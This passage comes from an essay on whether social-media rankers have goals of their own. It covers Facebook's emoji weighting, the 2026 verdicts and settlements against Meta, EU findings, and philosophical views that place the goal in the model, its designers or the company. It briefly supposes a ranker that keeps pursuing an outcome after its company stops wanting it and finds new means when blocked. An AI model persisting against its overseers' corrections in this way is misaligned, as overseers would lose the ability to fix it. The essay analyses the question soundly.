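The 2019 proposal to treat anger differently from the other emoji failed at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that the company had been cautious because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions. When Facebook eventually set anger's ranking weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity didn't fall.

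The lack of any downside is less surprising given how rarely people used the angry face. According to a 2020 document, people clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry faces would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. But they could still determine how a post ranked if it attracted little other engagement.

Facebook was more reluctant to remove the reshare boost. After a meeting in 2020, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider removal but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced MSI. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

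### Wanting anger and putting up with it

Zuckerberg argued in October 2021 that it would make no sense for Facebook to push angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want to appear next to it. The history of the angry-face reaction gives this some support. In September 2020, Facebook's managers learned that they could keep users active without rewarding anger. This was close to the earlier test of intention, in which the outcome is guaranteed anyway. The managers left the reaction's weight at zero, but would have restored it if they had wanted anger for its own sake.

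Facebook gave emoji reactions extra points partly because posts that drew them tended to keep users engaged, so it did want emotional responses in general, as a means to engagement. Anger got the extra points too because nobody separated it from love and laughter.

Zuckerberg's attitude to the reshare boost was different, because fixing it would have reduced interactions. Staff had told him about this trade-off, and at least past some point he preferred more interactions with more misinformation to fewer of both. That preference doesn't amount to wanting misinformation, and nothing in the documents suggests that he would have refused a fix that didn't reduce interactions. But "we never wanted it" is a weak excuse from someone who knew that curbing misinformation would mean fewer interactions and decided against it.

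Managers also knew more by late 2019 than they had in 2017. When Facebook left the angry face at five points in 2017, an employee had said only that harm was possible. By the time it rejected a separate, lower weight for anger in late 2019, its own researchers had measured the harm. If the later finding about users' activity also held then, Facebook gained nothing by accepting that harm.

The leaked documents are limited evidence, because many come from staff whose job was to look for harm, and a memo about a meeting doesn't establish why anyone made a decision. "Facebook" also included both the employees who warned and the managers who overruled them, so it isn't obvious whose wants count as the company's. Company spokesman Drew Pusateri said in an article carried by Canal Meio that Facebook had tested several versions of MSI before launch and done significant research. Even so, the friend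 who blames the company is largely right about this case, because people there chose to reward interactions, knew fairly soon what else they were getting, and fixed it mainly where doing so required little sacrifice.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. By then, complaints about the company were widening from angry politics to include compulsive use by children. Two juries considered those complaints within days of each other in 2026.

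In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. It added $3 million in punitive damages after finding malice, oppression or fraud, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

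The evidence on intent included a Meta document saying that to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as "tweens". This is good evidence that people at Meta wanted children to use the app, but it doesn't show that they wanted children to be ill. The verdict didn't require proof of that, because a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, whatever it intended. Under California law, even malice includes conscious disregard of other people's safety, as well as intent to injure them. The jury could therefore punish both companies for disregarding users' safety without finding that they wanted to injure anyone.

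Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app. Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform and not a social media site. The judge refused both companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google planned to appeal too. No appeals court ruling had been reported by early December.

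The trial is less relevant to learned behaviour than talk of addictive algorithms suggests. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. To get around it, KGM's lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Engineers write those features by hand, and a feed sorted by date could have both.

### New Mexico's factory

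The New Mexico case dealt with ranking in more detail. On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled people about the safety of its apps, and set a penalty of $375 million. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reports that the state's lawyer, Linda Singer, told the jury that "the output is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids" and called this Meta's choice. After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to treat and prevent the harm.

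The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies heavily on Meta's own documents. A May 2020 presentation included a graphic with arrows running from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". The graphic is a small causal diagram of how the company's choices affect an outcome, and staff used the presentation to think about those choices. An equivalent structure inside a ranking network would be a strong candidate for a represented goal.

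Other documents concern what Meta knew. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026), by Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, describes a 2017 exchange between a researcher and Adam Mosseri, who now heads Instagram. Mosseri wrote that 1.3% of Americans spending 30 hours or more a week on it "sounds like a lot". The researcher answered that whether the group was big enough to justify a response was a judgment call. Neither man sounds as if he wanted such heavy use, but both were discussing how much of a known harm to accept.

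The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also testified that recommendation algorithms select items according to goals their developers set. He said Meta could have chosen other goals, for instance by asking users more often what they value, and could have measured value over the long run instead of in the very short experiments it commonly used. The court took this as evidence that Meta had alternatives. The testimony also bears on whether the feed had learned a strategy for hooking people over months. Short experiments, like the one-day test that the calm clip won, would rarely select for such a strategy, so compulsive use was more probably a side effect of optimizing for immediate engagement.

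*Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Meta had denied interfering with any public right, such as access to clean air or water, and had pointed out that teenagers also use other companies' apps. Meta's lawyers also compared the platforms to a factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the advertising and other content as its product, and the harm to children as its pollution. A factory owner runs the plant to make the product, not the smoke, so under this comparison the harm is a by-product, though one that Meta knew about.

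Yet the judge did not order Meta to change the ranking objective. Biedscheid called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational" in the ruling, quoted in PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, and found that changing how Meta orders content would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, hide their like counts, and limit them to 90 hours a month across both apps. The cap averages about three hours a day and does not change the ranker's objective. Meta said it would appeal, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects that to take months if not years.

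### Settlements in the federal courts

In the largest case, a coalition of states accused Meta in federal court of deliberately designing its apps to addict children, hiding the risks and collecting data on users under 13. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August, and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profits first. Mosseri had just begun to defend the company's record when the two sides settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

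Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. With a separate agreement in Texas, the total could reach about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that minors get a default limit of two hours a day on the apps, which only a parent can lift, and the option of a feed without algorithmic personalisation. The limit drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms.

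That last clause suggests that Meta would accept less use by teenagers as long as its rivals didn't gain the hours it lost, and so that it wanted those hours partly to keep its place in the market. But any company would ask for such a clause in a negotiation, and a settlement doesn't establish what Meta intended.

School districts have brought similar claims. In May, the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky settled with Meta, Snap, TikTok's parent ByteDance and YouTube's parent Alphabet for a total of about $27 million. About 1,200 other districts were still suing. Reuters' *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district’s lawsuit* reports that the case brought by Tucson, Arizona, is due for trial in February 2027. The companies deny these allegations too.

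### Europe's concern with effects

The European Commission can enforce the Digital Services Act without showing what anyone wanted, because the act obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 and said that the act makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on users. The findings were that infinite scroll and similar features could put people into an "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called this depiction "categorically false".

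In July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram, citing their recommender systems along with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Eunews (2026) reports that by September neither Meta nor TikTok had offered commitments that would let the Commission close the cases. In November the Commission added a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos and needs a redesign. TikTok said the Commission had distorted how its platform works. The findings against both companies were still preliminary in early December, and each company could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

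The Commission has thus asked for a change to the ranking itself, which the New Mexico judge refused to order. Its theory of the harm is also the simplest. Virkkunen said that the algorithm serves more of the same whenever a user scrolls or likes a video, and a model that predicts only the next click would do that.

### Liability and goals

None of these decisions treats an algorithm as having a purpose of its own. The New Mexico ruling comes closest in its wording, calling the platforms a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, 2026). But "purpose" here means what the platforms were made to do, as it would for any tool. The findings behind the sentence are about what Meta knowingly designed and what its developers told the algorithm to pursue.

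A company can also be responsible for something that nobody there chose. In June 2019 an internal test at Instagram found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to groomers, adults who seek out children to abuse them, belonged to teenagers. Probably no one at Meta wanted this. The system recommended accounts like the ones a person already followed, and the groomers followed children's accounts. Béjar told the court that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, whatever those interests are. Attributing the goal to the company explains why the system connected people with accounts they would engage with, but not why it made these particular connections, which came from what the groomers did and what the model had learned. Meta's staff knew about the pattern after the test, so it is fair to ask what they tolerated from then on.

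The courts also didn't need to know how any of the ranking networks worked internally. If the harm and Meta's knowledge of it were the same, Meta would be just as liable for a network that only predicted clicks as for one that represented a teenager's restlessness and sought to increase it. Similarly, an owner may have to pay when a dog bites a visitor or a boiler bursts, though presumably only the dog wanted something.

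## Whether the goal belongs to the model, the training process or the company

Courts can hold a company liable without deciding where a feed's goal lies. But someone trying to change the feed needs to know, because changing a goal in the trained network requires a different approach from changing a goal held by the company's leaders. Philosophers have attributed such goals to the machine, to the people who built it and to larger systems that contain both. Some think the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundaries.

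### Goals of the recommender's own

The argument that recommenders have goals of their own starts from the textbook account of a rational agent. The agent has beliefs, which assign a probability to each outcome of each action, and preferences, which assign a number to how good each outcome would be. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its number and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

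X's ranker fits this picture surprisingly well. Phoenix supplies the probabilities, the scoring weights supply the utilities, and the score is the total.

But an insurer's spreadsheet also multiplies probabilities by values and ranks the results, and nobody thinks the spreadsheet wants the insurer to prosper. A person or a machine can do this arithmetic on someone else's behalf.

Butlin (2022) sets a stricter condition in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. A system has goals if it has learned to produce its outputs because of their effects over a whole course of interaction with its surroundings. An image classifier has a function, as a heart does, but no goal, because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A game-playing system trained by Q-learning meets the condition. Its training gives earlier moves credit for the high score they led to, so it learns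 to make moves that gain nothing immediately but make later points possible. Butlin also excludes most bandit systems, since the problems they are built for don't change in response to what they do.

By this standard, Phoenix has no goal, because it learned only to forecast responses. The simulated news recommender has one, because it learned to show unpopular items to get clicks later. YouTube's reinforcement learner probably has one too, with a horizon of a few hours.

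Pinterest's ranker is a harder case. Each of its networks learns by supervised learning, which on Butlin's account doesn't produce goals. But the repeated cycle of predicting later saves and retraining on the results looks a lot like Monte Carlo control, a simple method that Butlin counts as enough for a goal. In Monte Carlo control, the learner follows one policy for a while, records how much reward came after each choice, switches to the choices with the best averages, and repeats.

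On this account, a system's history also determines whether it has goals. Suppose engineers trained a smaller network to copy the simulated news recommender's choices. The copy would polarise partisans just as well, but oddly, the account implies that it would have no goals, because it learned only to match examples. Butlin accepts this. Using history may be a good way to classify agents, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the copy will show people.

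Engineers chose the reward in all these systems, but that alone doesn't seem to prevent the goal from belonging to the learner. An American eel didn't choose its goal of reaching the Sargasso Sea, yet it finds its own way there. Korinek and Balwit point out that parents instil goals in their children, and that much of religion and morality exists to reprogram people's goals. We usually consider a grown woman's honesty her own, even if her mother taught it to her.

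A better test of ownership is whether the goal persists after whoever supplied it has a change of heart. A daughter who learned honesty from her mother may stay honest even if her mother starts cheating at cards. X's ranker stops favouring replies as soon as someone edits a file, so any goal it has there belongs to the company. The simulated news recommender would keep collecting clicks after its company had lost interest in them. But persistence isn't enough, since a thermostat with its dial glued down also keeps its setting when its owner wants a different one. The news recommender lacks an honest person's ability to find new ways of being honest in new situations. If its usual items stopped annoying people, it couldn't find another way to get clicks.

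A ranker would have a goal of its own, in a fairly full sense, if it kept pursuing an outcome that the company no longer wanted and found new means when the old ones failed. No study has shown a deployed ranker doing both. If a ranker did both, the company couldn't fix the feed just by rewriting the objective. Engineers would have to retrain or replace the network, then check that the tendency was gone.

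### Goals borrowed from people

Perhaps a recommender's goals are real but borrowed. Nanay (2006) describes an influential argument of this kind from the philosopher John Searle. On this view, human thoughts have what philosophers call original intentionality, meaning that they are about things in their own right. A computer's states have only derived intentionality. They are about things because a programmer made them so, much as a shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it to remember the milk.

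Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that an AI system may act as if it is following a goal, and may set itself sub-goals, but the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the system. One of Popa's examples is an app that monitors mental health and, when unsure, overestimates the user's risk of self-harm. Popa explains this caution by the designers' wish for people to seek help, not by the workings of the software.

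A made-up case gives this view some support. Suppose a sleep clinic buys the video app's ranker and plays its patients the lowest-scoring clips because those clips put them to sleep. The network hasn't changed, but a clip that keeps someone watching until two in the morning is a success for the app and a failure for the clinic, so the standard of success comes from the people who use the scores.

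Dennett replies that human goals also come from outside. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and hibernates in a capsule until then, with a robot to protect it. For centuries the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, with nobody awake to instruct it. If its goals are only derived from the sleeper's, then ours are derived too, because evolution built us as machines for preserving genes. Evolution had no foresight, but Dennett doesn't think that makes our goals any less derived than the robot's.

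*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett fails to establish that human thoughts have only derived intentionality. On its reading, he seems to want to claim this while also denying any distinction between derived and original intentionality. It is hard to see how anyone could hold both views, since "only derived" has no meaning without the distinction.

The comparison with evolution is also a problem for the view that a ranker's goals must be borrowed. Evolution has no intentions. If it gave people goals anyway, then a process doesn't need intentions to create goals, and training might give a ranker goals that its designers never had. If only a being with intentions can give something else a goal, then evolution didn't give us ours, and Dennett's parallel with the robot fails. But anyone who takes this position still has to explain how our goals arose and why nothing similar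 could happen in training.

A tendency that served none of the designers' aims, and that survived their attempts to remove it, would be evidence against Popa's view. Popa might call it a design failure. In another of Popa's examples, a toy robot learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, then collides with the child. The robot acts on its intended goal but breaks a safety norm that its makers should have built in. The same description fits the Instagram system that recommended teenagers' accounts to groomers well. But "design failure" is a judgement about what people should have done, and it leaves open whether the system would find another way to the same result if they blocked this one.

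Popa gives the clearest account of who should act. The people who set the objective have to change it, and institutions that approved the product share the responsibility. Popa rejects the idea that a machine's ability to learn creates a gap in responsibility, so "the algorithm taught itself" is no excuse. What those responsible should do depends on whom the ranker is failing. According to Korinek and Balwit, if a system fails its own operator, the remedy is mostly better implementation, but if it serves the operator at other people's expense, fixing it generally takes outside intervention, such as laws or social norms.

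### Functions that nobody intended

A thing can also have a purpose because of its history, without anyone intending it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce and the noise didn't. Philosophers call this a selected-effects theory of function. Ruth Millikan, among others, used the idea to explain how one thing can come to represent another.

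An earlier theory, which Butlin traces to Larry Wright, was roughly that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a leak in a gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't its function. Similarly, a bug in a feed could disable the "not interested" button, so that engineers never see the complaints that would have led them to the bug. The bug would survive because it blocks complaints, but blocking complaints wouldn't be its function in the way that pumping blood is the function of a heart.

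Butlin excludes cases like gas leaks by following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who ties functions to particular processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Unlike gas leaks, both processes can build up complicated features that reliably bring about an outcome.

Training is one of these processes, so a trained tendency can have a function that no designer had in mind. In Krueger and colleagues' first unit test, learners with a high guess survived because that guess made the next number predictable. The high guess therefore had the function of making the next number predictable, although no learner could represent that function. An A/B test could give a feed's tendency a function in the same way. If a version that opens with quarrels wins a two-day test because quarrels leave people restless and restless people watch more the next evening, then making people restless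 is part of the function of its tendency to open with quarrels, even if the engineers never wanted that effect.

An experiment could show that a claim like this is wrong. Restlessness might be a by-product of something else that selection favoured, like the floppy ears of the tame foxes. In the two-evening example, the quarrel version won by 22 minutes to 20. If the company repeated the test but capped everyone's viewing on the second evening at ten minutes, the calm version should win by 20 minutes to 18. If the quarrel version still won, its success couldn't depend on extra viewing the next evening, and there would be no reason to think that restlessness was its function.

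Butlin reserves goals for whole systems that learn from the consequences of their actions. A ranker's preference for quarrels could therefore have the function of making people restless even if nothing in the app had that goal. The distinction between functions and goals also changes who has to act. The team that runs the launch tests would have to change what counts as winning. Rewriting the training objective would not address the problem, because that objective never mentioned restlessness.

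### Companies and crowds as agents

Engineers, launch teams and executives all shape what a ranker does, so the agent may be a larger group that includes them, most obviously the company. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can be agents, partly because of a puzzle about voting. Suppose three executives agree to launch a new ranker only if it both raises watch time and is safe for teenagers.

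| | Raises watch time? | Safe for teenagers? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most of the company's three executives think the ranker raises watch time, most think it is safe, and most oppose launching it. The company can't act on all three majority views without breaking its own rule, which is to launch a ranker if it raises watch time and is safe. If the executives vote on the two factual questions and the company follows the rule, it will launch a ranker that two of them oppose, so the company's decision isn't simply what most of them want.

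This view helps identify what Facebook wanted when some employees warned about angry posts and others overruled them. On this view, the company wanted what its way of deciding kept producing, which was more interactions and only those fixes that reduced interactions slightly. An objector will say that people made every one of those decisions, and that talk of the company's goal conceals who they were. Somebody wrote the rule that Ana, Ben and Carla follow, and somebody decided that they would vote on the factual questions instead of on the launch. That is a good reason to name individuals as well. But the company's aims can outlast all of them, which is hard to explain if the aims belong only to individuals.

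If the feed kept promoting quarrels after the company had made a serious and costly effort to stop them, that would be evidence against blaming the company, because the quarrels would no longer reflect what it wanted. It would also be doubtful that the company was an agent if its departments steered the ranker toward conflicting aims and had no way to settle the conflict. But if the company is the agent, replacing one executive or one model may achieve little. Regulators would do better to change what influences the company's decisions, by fining it for harm or by giving safety staff a veto, which in Ben's case would have stopped the launch.

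A still wider boundary includes the users. A *social machine*, a term that goes back to Tim Berners-Lee, is a system in which people serve as some of the parts. In the ESP game, for example, two strangers online see the same picture and score when they type the same word. They do best by typing the most obvious description, so the game produces accurate labels for huge numbers of pictures, although the players may only want to win. A video platform is similar in some ways. Viewers want to be entertained and creators want an audience, and their choices provide what the ranker uses to raise engagement.

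This wide view helps explain patterns that neither the model nor the company chose. For example, the Polish party that moved towards negative posts became part of the system that filled the feed with them.

The early cyberneticists asked whether a system acts to restore an outcome after something disturbs it. This is a better test of a large system's goals than the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. Such a large system does many things, and the slogan, taken literally, makes every side effect an aim. For example, a feed that exhausted its users until they quit would have the purpose of losing customers.

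Facebook disturbed the system of ranker, publishers and users when it stopped giving any weight to the angry-face reaction. If that system had been directed at anger, we would expect anger to have returned by another route. Instead, people saw disturbing content less often and stayed as active as before. That fits an aim of keeping people active better than an aim of making them angry, though angry-face reactions were too rare for this to be strong evidence.

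If the goal belongs to the whole system, including its users, retraining the network won't be enough, and someone has to change the rules under which people post and respond. Economists do this when they design auctions so that selfish bidders still arrive at a sensible price, but nobody has a general method for a platform with a billion users. Attributing the goal to the whole system also gives the company an excuse, since it can describe itself as one part among many. But the company, unlike its users, sets the scoring weights.

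### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues would say that these disagreements are unavoidable, because no single boundary is the correct one. They argue that any judgment about agency depends on four prior choices, which together they call a reference frame.

An agent must be an individual, separate from its surroundings. But a person and the stick she is using can count as one thing or two, depending on what she is doing with it. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Which parts of a system qualify as agents depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues conceded about their own method.

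An agent must also have a goal. Some trivial goal fits any behaviour, so the observer needs a further principle to pick out the real goals. Finally, an agent must adapt. If any change in output counts as adapting, a ranker adapts when it shows different clips to people with different histories. But if it always responds to the same history in the same way, an observer can equally well describe it as one fixed rule.

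Two people with different jobs might reasonably make these choices differently for the same feed.

| Choice | Engineer checking tonight's feed | Regulator reviewing the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system ends | the network and the scoring weights | these plus retraining, launch tests and staff |
| What counts as its action | putting one clip above another | launching one version over another |
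| What counts as its goal | a high total of predicted responses | growth or income |
| What counts as adapting | new scores when a user's history changes | a new feed when its effects on people change |

Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Neither is her real speed, but she can't choose any number she likes. Using either speed also gives the same answer about whether she will reach the buffet car before the next station.

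Similarly, the engineer and the regulator can disagree about what the agent is, but their choice of frame doesn't change what the feed will show if someone sets the weight on replies to zero, or if quarrels stop making people restless. Some frames are still more useful than others for a particular job. An engineer who has to repair the feed tonight gains nothing from a frame that includes the board of directors. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, so a robot can be an agent while it works and a piece of metal when somebody scraps it.

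Judging frames by their usefulness also has a problem, because people can find a frame useful for bad reasons as well as good ones. A company facing a lawsuit may prefer to draw the boundary around a network that only forecasts clicks, while its opponents may prefer one that includes every executive with even slight involvement. The best way to stop either side from choosing the boundary is to apply the rule that the plumber's case suggested and, before anyone looks at the evidence, to specify the change and the time allowed.

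Whether X's ranker looks like an agent depends on the frame, and the verdict changes as the boundary widens from Phoenix to the scoring weights and then to the company that edits them. The choice of frame would matter much less if every sensible frame gave the same verdict. For example, a ranker that kept making people restless against the company's wishes, and found new material whenever moderators removed the old, would look like an agent whether or not the observer included the staff.

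The choice of frame also affects how a court or regulator should word an order. If an order tells a company to stop its algorithm from targeting teenagers, the company can reply that its network targets nobody, which is true if the frame is narrow enough. An order to halve teenagers' viewing after midnight within six months avoids that argument. The company would have to change whichever part of the system was keeping them up, including its own launch decisions.
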